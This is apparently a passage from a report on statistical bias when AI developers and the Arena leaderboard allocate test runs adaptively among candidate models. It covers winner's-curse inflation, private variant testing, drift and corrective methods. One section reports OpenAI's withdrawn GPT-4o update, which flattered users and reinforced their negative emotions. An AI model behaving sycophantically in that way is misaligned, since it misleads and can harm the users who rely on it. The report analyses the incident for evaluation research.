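| Study | Correct winner, set or ranking | Regret | Bias of the winner's score | Bias of the gap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | | | | |
| Lyu and colleagues | Yes | | | | |
| Xie and colleagues | | Yes | | | |
| Tolochinsky and colleagues | Yes | | | | |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Yes | | | | |
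| Xue and colleagues | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Kher and colleagues | Two simulated systems | | | | One system at a time |

Both bias columns are empty, and the only coverage entry is for the number of prompts for a single system. These gaps exist because most of the studies were designed to find the best model cheaply, and several say that precise scores for the weaker models are a waste of money. But if a developer uses the winner's score or its lead from such a test, nobody has checked how accurate those numbers are.

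A researcher with a stored table could supply the missing results without running any model again. They could subtract each winner's full-table average from its reported score, do the same for the gap, and average the differences over the repetitions.

Some newer work guarantees coverage instead of measuring it. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) construct a confidence sequence for one new model on a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated probability, so the guarantee holds whenever a developer stops. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) addresses finding the best K models with this kind of guarantee.

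*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a language model to predict which of two models people will prefer on each prompt, and chooses prompts based on those predictions. The chance of stopping and naming the worse model stays below a chosen limit even if the predictions are poor. This guarantee covers the choice of winner but does not limit how exaggerated the measured preference is.

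### What a replay cannot show

Stored scores stay fixed, but during a live test a provider may update a model, or the web pages that an agent searches may change. Such drift can create a false lead, as it did in the simulated clinical trials. Researchers could add artificial drift to the stored scores, but they would have to guess its size and shape.

The AlpacaEval table holds the verdicts of one AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which was also one of the models compared and clearly won. Zhou and colleagues made a second version without GPT-4 Turbo as a candidate, because its lead made the task too easy. Both versions treat the judge's verdicts as the truth, so a replay cannot show whether they were right. Zouhar and colleagues warn that human judges may also become stricter during a test, because they see mostly good translations as the weak models are dropped. This is now a practical concern, since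 the translation contest they studied used dynamic allocation live in 2026.

The decision to stop is the hardest thing to reproduce. PULSE's 46% saving is the difference between the budgets at which two rules reach 95% accuracy, and only someone with the full table can see when that happens. A developer running a test does not know the true winner and has to decide when to stop in some other way. If the developer follows a written rule, like the one in GittinsEval, a researcher can replay it. If the team looks at the scores every morning and stops when its favourite is ahead, the reported lead will be too large, and a researcher cannot work out by how much from a stored table.

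## What is known of practice at AI developers and leaderboards

OpenAI has published an account of how it tests updates, and Arena, a widely used public leaderboard, publishes its testing policies. Neither shows an AI developer using Thompson sampling, or a similar rule, to divide test runs between candidate models before a release. These documents cover only a small part of what developers do, so they don't rule it out. The biases described so far would affect a release decision if a developer shifted runs towards the leading model and then relied on the resulting scores. Some documented practices come close to this, and others cause similar errors without any adaptive allocation.

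### Choosing among finished candidates

Developers often have several finished versions of a model to choose from. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), these versions typically do well on different tasks but perform similarly overall, and a clear lead on a leaderboard can determine which one they choose. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which develops such models. Arena also states that AI companies test many variations before a release to find the best one. As the earlier calculations showed, picking the top scorer overstates its score even under equal allocation.

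OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and reinforced their negative emotions, then withdrew it days later. OpenAI often tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them into one candidate. It evaluates the candidate with benchmarks, conversations with in-house experts, safety tests and an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new model. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI does not say how it divides users between the models, or whether the split changes with the results.

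On April 24, 2025, OpenAI launched an update even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The benchmark results generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the update. OpenAI began a full withdrawal on April 28.

A better allocation rule would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so even an unbiased estimate of user approval could have favoured the update. Selection bias may have contributed, since each of the combined changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes the problem arose because the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

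### Advice to use bandits

Some practitioners recommend Thompson sampling for comparing models. Ron Au did so in a talk at the AI Engineer conference in 2026 (Conffab's transcript is titled *Multi-Armed Bandits*). Au's example is a team that tests four models on 1,000 prompts and pays an AI judge to score every answer. Au advises the team to keep testing until it is about 95% sure which model is the right choice, instead of budgeting for a fixed number of prompts. Au also suggests checking the result against the team's usual tests.

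This would save money, but a 95% threshold can give false alarms much more than 5% of the time. When Thall and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with constant checking, even a 99% threshold gave false alarms in 18% of trials, and a 95% threshold would give more.

Au explains statistical confidence with a jar of jelly beans in two flavours. If the jar is evenly mixed, the first five beans will all be fruit-flavoured about 3% of the time. But someone who eats 100 beans and keeps checking for five fruit-flavoured ones in a row will find them about 81% of the time.

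The talk also does not mention that the winner's reported score and lead will tend to be too high.

### How Arena divides its votes

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, compares models in "battles". A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site must choose which two models to show each time, so it has the same allocation problem as a developer comparing candidate models.

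Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, proposed showing each pair with a probability proportional to

s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

where n is the number of votes on that pair so far and s measures how variable they are. The expression is proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. If s is the same, a pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to appear next as a pair with 1,000.

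This rule sends votes to the pairs with the most uncertain results, whereas Thompson sampling favours models that are winning. A model that starts badly therefore still gets votes.

Chiang and colleagues tested the adaptive rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. Random sampling needed 6,800 votes to estimate pairwise win rates to a given precision, while the adaptive rule needed 4,400. The difference was much smaller for the models' overall scores, which took 17,200 votes with random sampling and 16,400 with the adaptive rule. This is probably because a model's overall score draws on its battles with every opponent, so it matters less which pairs get the votes.

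Arena does not seem to have followed this rule in practice. Singh and colleagues found that between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. In a reply to the paper, Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated April 30, usually gives public models equal chances of selection but allows extra sampling for "new and/or leading public models". An undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also allows adjustments for user experience but leaves out that example. Showing leading models more often shifts votes toward them, as Thompson sampling does, although Arena does it for a different reason.

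### How the scores allow for unequal sampling

Arena's scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single number for its strength. On the Elo scale familiar from chess, a model with a lead of d points should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its battles. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52.4%.

The scoring model accounts for the strength of each opponent, but it simplifies by giving each competitor a single score. If model A is unusually good against model B, showing that pair more often raises A's score. Chiang and colleagues therefore weight each vote by 1/P, where P is the probability that the site would show that pair. Each vote on a pair that appears a tenth as often then counts ten times as much, so every pair has the same influence on average.

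For the win rate of a single pair, these weights remove the bias from adaptive allocation. In each battle, the pair appears with probability P. If a win counts as 1/P and everything else as zero, the average contribution is P × (win rate)/P, which is the true win rate. This works even if P depends on earlier results, as long as it is known and never zero. The confidence intervals also require P to stay above some minimum and approach a fixed value over time, a condition that resembles stability.

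In July 2025, Arena introduced what it called an improved version of the weighting, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The new weights are inversely proportional to how frequently battles appear. If this frequency is the number of battles that took place, rather than the probability of showing them, the correction is weaker. Weighting each of a pair's N votes by 1/N gives the pair's ordinary win rate, S/N, which can be biased if N depends on the results, as with the measured pass rates in the three-run example.

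Both versions of the policy nevertheless state that the scores remain unbiased no matter how Arena sets the sampling probabilities. That claim is too strong if the weights use counts. The remaining bias is probably small for models with thousands of votes, because Arena adjusts sampling much more mildly than plain Thompson sampling does and a few lucky early votes soon have little effect.

The weighting also made the confidence intervals wider, so more models now tie. Arena shows a range of possible ranks beside each model, based on which intervals overlap. The best rank in the range is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's.

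A reader who checks the leaderboard every day can still find false differences between models. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and examined their ranks 200 times as results came in. Rank intervals designed for a single look at the 5% error level were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of simulated runs. The simulated models all attempted the same items, so the figures apply to Arena's battles only by analogy.

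### The dispute over private variants

Singh and colleagues also complained, more seriously, that Arena allows developers to test several variants of a model under code names and choose which to release, while the scores of the others stay private. They counted 27 such variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4 in 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March of that year. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard.

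To measure how much a developer could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's own models. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected, correctly, that the two confidence intervals overlapped. The published margins imply that two identical models would differ by at least 17 points more than a quarter of the time. But a developer can gain from this noise by reporting the better of two scores, which with these margins would add about 6 points on average.

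They also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference in how much visitors liked the answers.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the gain from testing many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures for the gain in its simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, objects that the simulated variants differed in true quality. Choosing a better model is a legitimate use of a test, so only the part of the gain that comes from luck is a bias. Arena simulated 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of about 11 points.

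A simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose all the variants are equally good, the strengths of their opponents are known, and each variant wins half its battles. After 1,000 votes, the standard error of a variant's score is about 11 points. The top score is then too high by these amounts on average:

| Votes per variant | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
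| 1,000 | 6 points | 17 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 4 points | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |

Arena is right that 100 points is far too much to attribute to luck. But its policy requires only 1,000 votes before it lists a model, though it usually collects more. With 1,000 votes, the error is nearly twice as large as with 3,000. An extra 22 points would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to about 53%, but could move the model up several places where scores are close.

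Nobody outside the companies knows how much any of them gained. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, and Meta may not have chosen its variant by Arena score.

### Allocation, choosing and withholding

Unequal sampling, selection of the best variant and unpublished scores cause different problems. Unequal sampling mainly affects precision, since a model that appears in 3% of battles has a wider error margin than one that appears in 34%. Arena's weighting can correct much of its effect on the scores themselves.

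Frequent sampling also gives a developer more of Arena's prompts to learn from. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate against another model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on the exam benchmark MMLU fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard. Any gain would be a real improvement on Arena's type of prompt, so this problem is separate from statistical bias.

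New votes dilute the luck in the top variant's score, though no weighting of the votes can remove it. If the chosen variant got 1,000 votes before release and 2,000 afterwards, and Arena pools them all, an initial error of 22 points falls to about 7.

Withholding the other scores does not change the winner's score, but it prevents readers from judging how inflated that score is. In the table, the same result could be 6 or 25 points too high, depending on how many variants the developer tried. Arena's first response was that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, which stops developers from simply reporting their highest result. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that this did not address the main point, which is that a company can still test dozens of models, release the top scorer and leave the other scores unpublished.

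A developer can make the same mistake internally. If a team tries 27 versions and shows its managers only the winner's score, the managers can't tell how much of the lead is luck.

Meta's case also involved a separate problem, because even an unbiased score for one version of a model is not evidence about another. The model Meta had listed on Arena was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and Arena said in a statement that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

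### What Arena has changed

LMSYS (2024), which then ran Arena, published a policy on anonymous testing in March 2024, so the practice was not secret. However, Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew they could test several variants at once. LMArena made this option explicit for all developers in its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* and promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

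Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its release. In its earlier reply, Arena had proposed requiring 2,000 new votes, but only for models with more than ten variants tested in parallel. The rule it adopted applies regardless of the number of variants but does not specify how many votes are enough.

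Arena now requires developers that want an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end.

Arena has not adopted the paper's two main proposals on private testing, which were to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. Under the 2026 policy, a developer can still test several variants, see their scores privately and withdraw any of them.

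### Where drift comes from in AI testing

Drift can create a false lead when candidates are tested at different times, as the simulated clinical trials showed. In AI testing, drift often comes from a model that changes while its name stays the same. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between May 2024 and May 2025. In March 2025, Willison warned software developers that the model behind one of its names, chatgpt-4o-latest, tended to change without notice. Neither account measures how much the updates changed any test score.

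The scoring can change too. In October 2026, Arena replaced simple rules for detecting when an agent's computer commands failed with an AI judge. The old rules sometimes counted correct tests as failures and missed real errors. Arena reported that many models had shifted as a result, but it gave no figures and changed the scoring formula at the same time, so the effect of the new judge alone is unknown.

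Changes in live web content may also shift scores over time. Kher and colleagues note that agents attempting GAIA questions retrieve current web pages, so a question could become easier if someone posts the answer, or harder if a page disappears. They did not measure the size of this effect.

The mix of user prompts is easier to measure. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new type of battle that starts in the middle of a conversation. These battles brought in longer and harder prompts.

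Battles give some protection against such changes because both models answer the same prompt, so neither gains an advantage if prompts become harder for every model equally. The protection fails when the new prompts suit some models better than others. For example, a model that wins 60% of its battles in English and 45% in other languages would win 56.4% overall with the 2023 mix and 53.5% with the 2025 mix, a difference of about 20 points on Arena's scale. If Arena had retired the model in 2023, its score would still reflect the older, more favourable mix.

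Singh and colleagues simulated a stronger version of this with four models and two types of task. When one model was removed halfway through, just as the second type of task became common, the final ranking changed completely.

A developer comparing its own candidates offline can avoid nearly all of this by keeping the model weights and settings fixed, using the same items and the same version of the judge throughout, and giving agents stored copies of web pages. If it also draws the items in random order, the pass rates should not drift, and one of the main objections to adaptive allocation in medicine no longer applies. In a live A/B test, however, the developer cannot hold its users' requests constant. If it moves users towards the leading model from day to day, as Au recommends for products in use, a change in those requests can produce a false lead.

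## Corrections and test designs for a release decision

Fixing the items and settings removes most drift, but the number of runs each model gets and the model the developer reports can still depend on the results. The developer can correct the scores afterwards or design the test so that the final comparison needs no correction. Most corrections make the scores noisier, and some require the developer to keep records starting with the first run.

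### Weighting each run by its probability

The 1/P weights that Chiang and colleagues proposed for Arena's votes are an example of inverse-probability weighting, which can also correct pass rates. The estimate of a model's pass rate is

(1/T) × sum over all T runs of (result/e if the model got the run, 0 if it did not)

A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, T is the total number of runs in the test, and e is the probability, just before each run, that it will go to this model. As with Arena's votes, the weights cancel the allocation probabilities, so each run contributes μ on average. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) explains that this estimate avoids the usual bias because T is fixed, whereas the model's number of runs depends on how lucky its results are.

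The three-run example shows the effect if the last run is assigned partly at random. Two models each pass half the time and get one run each. The model that the old rule would have picked now gets the last run with probability 0.8, and the other gets it with probability 0.2. A was certain to get its first run, so its weighted estimate is the average of its first result and its weighted last result.

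| First two runs | A's chance of the last run | A's ordinary pass rate, on average | A's weighted estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| A passes, B fails | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| A fails, B passes | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Both fail | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Average of the four cases | | 0.4625 | 0.5 |

The weighted estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. In the third row, A's estimate is 0% nine times out of ten and 250% one time out of ten. If A's chance of getting the last run were 1%, the estimate would be 0% in 199 tests out of 200 and 5,000% in the other.

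Weighting cannot make up for runs that had no chance of happening. Under the original rule, A never gets the last run in the third row, so the weighted estimate there is always 0. The overall average falls to 0.4375, which has the same bias as the ordinary pass rate. The same problem affects a dropped model, which has no chance of another run for the rest of the test.

The developer also has to know e for every run. Thompson sampling doesn't calculate this probability when it picks a model, so the developer has to work it out, for instance by repeating the random draws several thousand times before each run. The method doesn't suit rules that always test the model with the highest index, such as UCB, because they make e always 0 or 1.

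The noise is a serious problem in short tests. When Nie and colleagues tried weighting on a rule that picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise tests the leader, the mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the ordinary average.

### Reducing the noise

The doubly robust version starts from a guess g at the model's pass rate, based only on earlier results. Each run then contributes

g + (result − g)/e if the model got the run, and g if it did not

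The correction term averages μ − g, so adding it to the guess g gives an unbiased estimate even if the guess is poor. A good guess reduces the noise because the weight multiplies only the difference between the result and the guess. For a model with a 50% pass rate and a 5% chance of being assigned the run, a correct guess cuts the variance of the run's contribution from 9.75 to 5. PULSE uses the same idea, with predicted scores as the guesses. *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) reports simulations in which doubly robust intervals were substantially shorter than those from simple weighting.

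However, the usual interval can still be wrong. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which two equal candidates split the first half of a test evenly, and the leader then gets 90% of the second half. With a good guess of each candidate's mean, the variance of each later contribution is σ²/0.9 for the leader and σ²/0.1 for the other candidate, nine times as much. Each candidate leads in some repetitions of the test and trails in others, so its estimates follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one. This mixture isn't normal, even when the test is long.

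Their solution is to give the contributions unequal weights h:

estimate = sum of (h × contribution) / sum of h

The simplest choice is h = √e. Each contribution has variance of about σ²/e, so multiplying it by √e brings the variance to about σ², however likely the model was to get the run. At e = 0.04, the method multiplies a surprising result by 5 instead of 25. A second choice reduces the influence of unlikely runs further, using the current Thompson sampling probability to forecast whether the model will keep getting runs. Both choices introduce a small bias because the sum of the weights depends on the results, but it disappears in long tests.

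The proof requires e to shrink more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of the run. Plain Thompson sampling gives a clearly weaker model too few runs to meet this condition. Hadad and colleagues therefore simulated a version with three candidates in which e never fell below t^(−0.7)/3. Coverage was roughly right after 100,000 runs, even though the weakest candidate sometimes got only about 50 runs. In a 400-run test, the same floor guarantees a model only about 6 runs on average, so a developer would need a much higher floor.

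In these simulations, the ordinary average often had the smaller typical error, particularly when the candidates differed a lot, so the main reason to use adaptive weights is to get a trustworthy interval rather than a more accurate score.

### Comparing models within batches

A developer can avoid logging a probability for every run if it changes the allocation only between batches. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, compare two candidates within each batch and then combine the results. To test whether the true gap is δ, they calculate

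Z = (1/√B) × sum over the B batches of (measured gap − δ)/s

where s = σ√(1/N_A + 1/N_B) is the standard error of the gap in that batch, and N_A and N_B are the two models' runs in it. The 95% interval contains every δ for which Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

Each batch adds the same amount of variance to Z, however unevenly the rule divided the runs. This is not true when batches are weighted by their precision, as in the earlier analysis by block. After a lucky lead in the first batch, the rule splits the second batch more unevenly. The second batch is then less precise, so the lucky first batch gets more weight.

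The correction slightly widens the interval. In the earlier example of drift, with splits of 50 to 50 and 80 to 20, the standard error of the gap rises from 7.5 points to 7.6. If the second split is 98 to 2, it rises from 9.6 to 10.8.

Zhang and colleagues simulated batches of 25 runs in which each candidate had at least a 10% chance of being assigned each run. With fewer than about 300 runs in total, their batch method controlled false alarms more reliably than adaptive weights did. From about 500 runs, both methods controlled false alarms, and adaptive weights had slightly more power. When success rates drifted but the gap between candidates stayed constant, only the batch method reliably controlled false alarms.

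The method requires runs from both models in every batch, so neither can be dropped. Even a 10% chance of being assigned each run is rather low for batches of 25, because a model would get no runs in about 7% of them. A developer can avoid this by assigning each model a minimum number of runs per batch.

### Allowing for the choices the rule made

Nie and colleagues' conditional likelihood method takes the sequence of choices as given. It asks which pass rates best explain the results among all the results that would have led to those choices. The method maximises

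sum of log(probability of each result) + sum of log(probability of each choice) − log Z

where Z now stands for the total probability, at the assumed pass rates, of all the records that lead to the same sequence of choices. If a rule neglected a model, the model's early results were probably bad, so bad results are weaker evidence that the model is poor. The estimate therefore moves up.

In the original three-run example, the last run goes to B only if A failed and B passed. Given that choice, A was certain to have failed, so the failure provides no information about A's pass rate. Nie and colleagues address this by adding random noise to the numbers that the rule compares, so that other results could also have led to the same choice. The developer must therefore adopt the method before testing, know the rule exactly and approximate Z by computer.

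In Thompson sampling tests of 24 to 80 runs, the method removed 63% to 81% of the original bias and reduced the mean squared error by 10% to 38%. Using half the runs to guide the allocation and the other half to estimate the scores increased the error by 10% to 30%. The experiments did not measure coverage.

### Intervals that hold at any time

A confidence sequence puts a wider interval around the score but leaves the score itself uncorrected. Its guarantee holds for all sample sizes at once, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, so it also holds for whatever number of runs an adaptive rule produces.

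Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula. Rescaled for scores between 0 and 1, it is

m ± 0.85 × √((log log(2N) + 0.72 × log(10.4/α))/N)

where m is the measured pass rate, N is the model's number of runs and α is the permitted error rate. With α = 0.05, the margin is about 20 points after 100 runs and 10 points after 400. For pass rates near 50%, the usual margins are 10 and 5 points. Howard and colleagues recommend more complicated versions in practice, one of which stays under twice the usual width over a very wide range of sample sizes.

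The developer can compute the intervals without knowing the allocation probabilities, and the intervals also work with UCB rules and when candidates are dropped. They remain valid even if someone checks the scores every morning and stops the test at any point. But the score at the center of each interval is still biased, and drift can still produce a false lead.

### Why the winner needs a separate correction

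These corrections, like Yan and Zhong's results for wider posteriors, apply to a model that the developer names before the test. The exception is the batch method, which targets the gap between two models. A 95% interval misses the true score 5% of the time, and a model whose score is far too high is the most likely to win. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. With 27 equally good variants, the top scorer's usual interval would contain its true score only about half the time.

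Simultaneous intervals, as in PULSE's main theorem, solve this because in at least 95% of tests they all contain their true values, including the winner's. The simplest way to construct them is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of models. With 100 runs per model and pass rates near 50%, this widens the margin from 9.8 points to 12.5 for four models and 15.6 for 27. The same division makes confidence sequences valid for the winner. With four models, their margin is about 22 points after 100 runs, and it remains valid however the test allocates runs, drops models, stops and picks the winner.

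These intervals are wider than necessary when one model is far ahead, because luck then contributed little to its win. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) introduces a version that narrows towards the usual interval as the winner's lead grows.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) also corrects the winner's score itself. One example is JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training at 13 American sites. One site, in San Jose, raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the others showed little effect. A later study tried the same programme at 12 new sites and found a loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the trial, the best site's estimated effect was too large about 85% of the time, and the usual 95% interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

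The correction uses the fact that the winner's score had to be higher than the runner-up's. Suppose the winner scored x, the runner-up scored r, and the winner's score has standard error s. The corrected estimate is the true score μ for which

(1 − Φ((x − μ)/s)) / (1 − Φ((r − μ)/s)) = ½

A model with this true score would score above x in half the cases where it beat r. Replacing ½ with 0.025 and 0.975 gives the two ends of a 95% interval. The table shows the results for a winner that passed 60 of 100 runs, with a standard error of 5 points. The usual interval is 50% to 70%.

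| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| 55% | 58% | 40% to 70% |
| 59% | 44% | Below 0% to 67% |

The correction changes almost nothing when the winner has a clear lead, but it is useless when the lead is one point, because nobody would act on an estimate of 44% for a model that passed 60 of 100 runs. The estimate is so low because the method requires correct coverage for each possible winner separately, and a narrow win provides very little information beyond the fact that the model won.

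Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid that uses a simultaneous interval to limit the size of the correction. The hybrid has the right coverage on average over the possible winners, but not for each winner separately. In their study of American neighbourhoods chosen for social mobility, the average interval was 1.1 percentile points wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid and 21.5 with the fully conditional method.

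*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stronger guarantee by choosing the winner partly at random. Because a close rival could also have won, a win is weaker evidence that the model's score was lucky, and the intervals stay short. In the paper's first example, the older conditional intervals were about six times as long as the new ones. However, the developer will sometimes choose a model that did not score highest, which may be hard to explain to colleagues. Bakshi and colleagues argue that a claim about one particular winner needs the stronger guarantee. A developer that mainly wants its release scores to be right on average, whichever model wins, can probably use the hybrid.

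For JOBSTART, both corrected intervals were close to the usual one, and Andrews and colleagues concluded that luck in choosing the site could not by itself explain the failed replication. If a model performs worse than expected after release, its developer could use the same corrections to check whether selection bias explains the shortfall.

Shrinking scores towards a common average is a simpler alternative, but it depends heavily on the assumed spread of true scores. When Andrews and colleagues estimated a normal prior from the neighbourhood data, coverage ranged from 1% to just over 80% across metropolitan areas. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes a package for model leaderboards that adjusts scores for selection and shows how often each model would take each rank.

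The formula in the table assumes normal scores with fixed numbers of runs. After Thompson sampling, a developer would first have to produce scores with approximately normal errors, for instance by using adaptive weights. Hadad and colleagues suggest combining the methods in this way. Both corrections rely on approximations, so applying one after the other may be unreliable in a 400-run test, and changing the test is usually easier.

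### Keeping the contenders in the test

Giving every model a minimum share of runs makes both the ordinary scores and the corrections more reliable. For two models near 50% that share 400 runs, the standard error of the gap is 8.3 points if the weaker one gets 10% of the runs, 6.3 at 20%, 5.5 at 30% and 5.0 with an equal split. With a 20% minimum, weighting also never multiplies a result by more than 5. The developer can still drop hopeless models, as long as nobody later uses the scores they had when dropped as measurements.

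Top-two Thompson sampling moves runs to the runner-up automatically, because a coin toss decides whether the leader or a challenger gets each run.

Suppose models A, B and C have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% of being the best. Plain Thompson sampling would choose each model for the next run with that same probability. The top-two rule with a fair coin would choose A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. If only two models remain, each gets the next run half the time regardless of the results so far, so the allocation no longer biases the new results.

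*Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) proves that, in long tests where top-two Thompson sampling uses a fair coin to choose between its two sampled candidates, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks at least half as fast as under the best possible rule. This guarantee covers finding the best model, but the winner's score still needs a correction or new runs.

Testing all the contenders on the same items makes the estimated gap between them more precise without requiring more tests. With the top-two rule, a developer could test both the leader and the challenger on each item instead of tossing a coin to choose one. This seems a sensible variation, although Russo's proofs do not cover it.

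### A confirmation stage

The most dependable solution is to use adaptive testing only to find the contenders, then test those models again on new items with a fixed number of runs each. The earlier results decide which models are retested but cannot affect the new scores, so the ordinary pass rates and confidence intervals are valid. The developer also doesn't need a record of allocation probabilities.

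For two models near 50% with 150 new runs each, the standard error of the gap is

√(2 × 0.25/150) = 5.8 points

If both models attempt the same items and their results correlate at 0.7, the standard error falls to 3.2 points. At $3.76 per run, the 300 runs cost about $1,130.

That takes three quarters of the $1,500 budget from the first example and leaves about 100 runs to screen four models. With 25 runs each, a model that is 10 points better than a rival will score below it about 24% of the time, compared with 8% if each model gets 100 runs. The best model misses the final only if at least two rivals overtake it, but that risk is not negligible. Andrews and colleagues found a similar loss in their JOBSTART simulations, where using half the data to choose a site and half to measure it reduced the average effect of the chosen site by over 25%.

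In return, the final comparison is unbiased and more precise. Equal allocation among all four models would give a standard error of 7.1 points for the gap between any two, compared with 5.8 here. Even so, 150 runs per model give 80% power only if the true gap is at least about 16 points with separate items or 9 points with shared ones. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 470 shared items and $3,500.

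A confirmation stage can fail in several ways:

- The developer tests only the winner again and compares it with the loser's old score. In the earlier two-model calculation, this left a false gap of 2.8 points.
- The developer chooses again from the new results. With two equal models and 150 runs each, the higher score is too high by 2.3 points on average, or 1.3 with shared items. To avoid this, the developer should name the expected winner beforehand and report its lead even if it turns out negative.
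- The developer reuses the items. If it changes the model after a disappointing result and tests it on the same 150 items, those items have become part of the screening.

### Keeping some of the early results

Ignoring the first stage wastes information about the chosen model. Cohen and Sackrowitz showed how to use some of it without bias in a two-stage drop-the-losers test. Let z be the chosen model's pooled score, r the runner-up's first-stage score, and s₁ and s₂ the standard errors of the chosen model's first-stage and second-stage scores. For normal scores, the estimate is

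z − (s₂²/q) × φ(w)/Φ(w), where q = √(s₁² + s₂²) and w = q(z − r)/s₁²

The second-stage score alone is unbiased. The formula averages it over all the ways the same pooled score could have been split between the stages, counting only splits in which the model still beats r in the first stage. This removes some noise without adding bias.

In the earlier example with 100 and then 300 runs, s₁ is 5 points and s₂ is 2.9. If the pooled score is 51%, the estimate is 50.5% when the runner-up scored 47% and 50.1% when it scored 50%. For two equal models, the estimate's typical error is about 2.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the new runs alone and 2.5 for the biased pooled score.

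The gain is modest, and the formula works only if the developer followed the planned rule. It also cannot help with a dropped model that has no new runs. The developer still has to retest both models to estimate the size of the gap between them.

### Choosing a remedy for the decision

The right remedy depends on what the decision-maker needs to know.

| Question | Suitable test | What to report |
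|---|---|---|
| Which model is best? | Top-two sampling or elimination in rounds, with shared items | The choice, and how often the procedure chooses correctly in simulations |
| How good is it? | New runs for the chosen model | Its score on the new runs, or the two-stage estimate |
| How much better is it? | New runs for both models on the same items | The gap on those items, with its interval |
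| Is it above a safety threshold? | New runs for the chosen model on the safety test | A lower confidence limit for its score |

If the developer only needs to pick one of several versions that cost the same to run, it can ignore the bias in the scores and spend the whole budget on choosing well. If the test is already over and new runs are impossible, simultaneous confidence sequences are the safest option, though with a few hundred runs they will often be too wide to support a decision.

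With a safety threshold, the direction of the error in a model's score matters more than its size. An inflated score for the chosen model can lead the developer to release a model that should have failed. If a dropped model's score is too low, the developer may lose a good candidate, but the error does no direct harm because that model won't be released.

Suppose a model must pass at least 90% of a safety test, and four candidates each truly pass 88%. Each candidate is run 100 times. A single candidate named in advance reaches the threshold by luck 33% of the time, but at least one of the four does so 80% of the time. A developer that releases the best scorer will therefore usually believe that the model's true pass rate is at least 90% when it is 88%.

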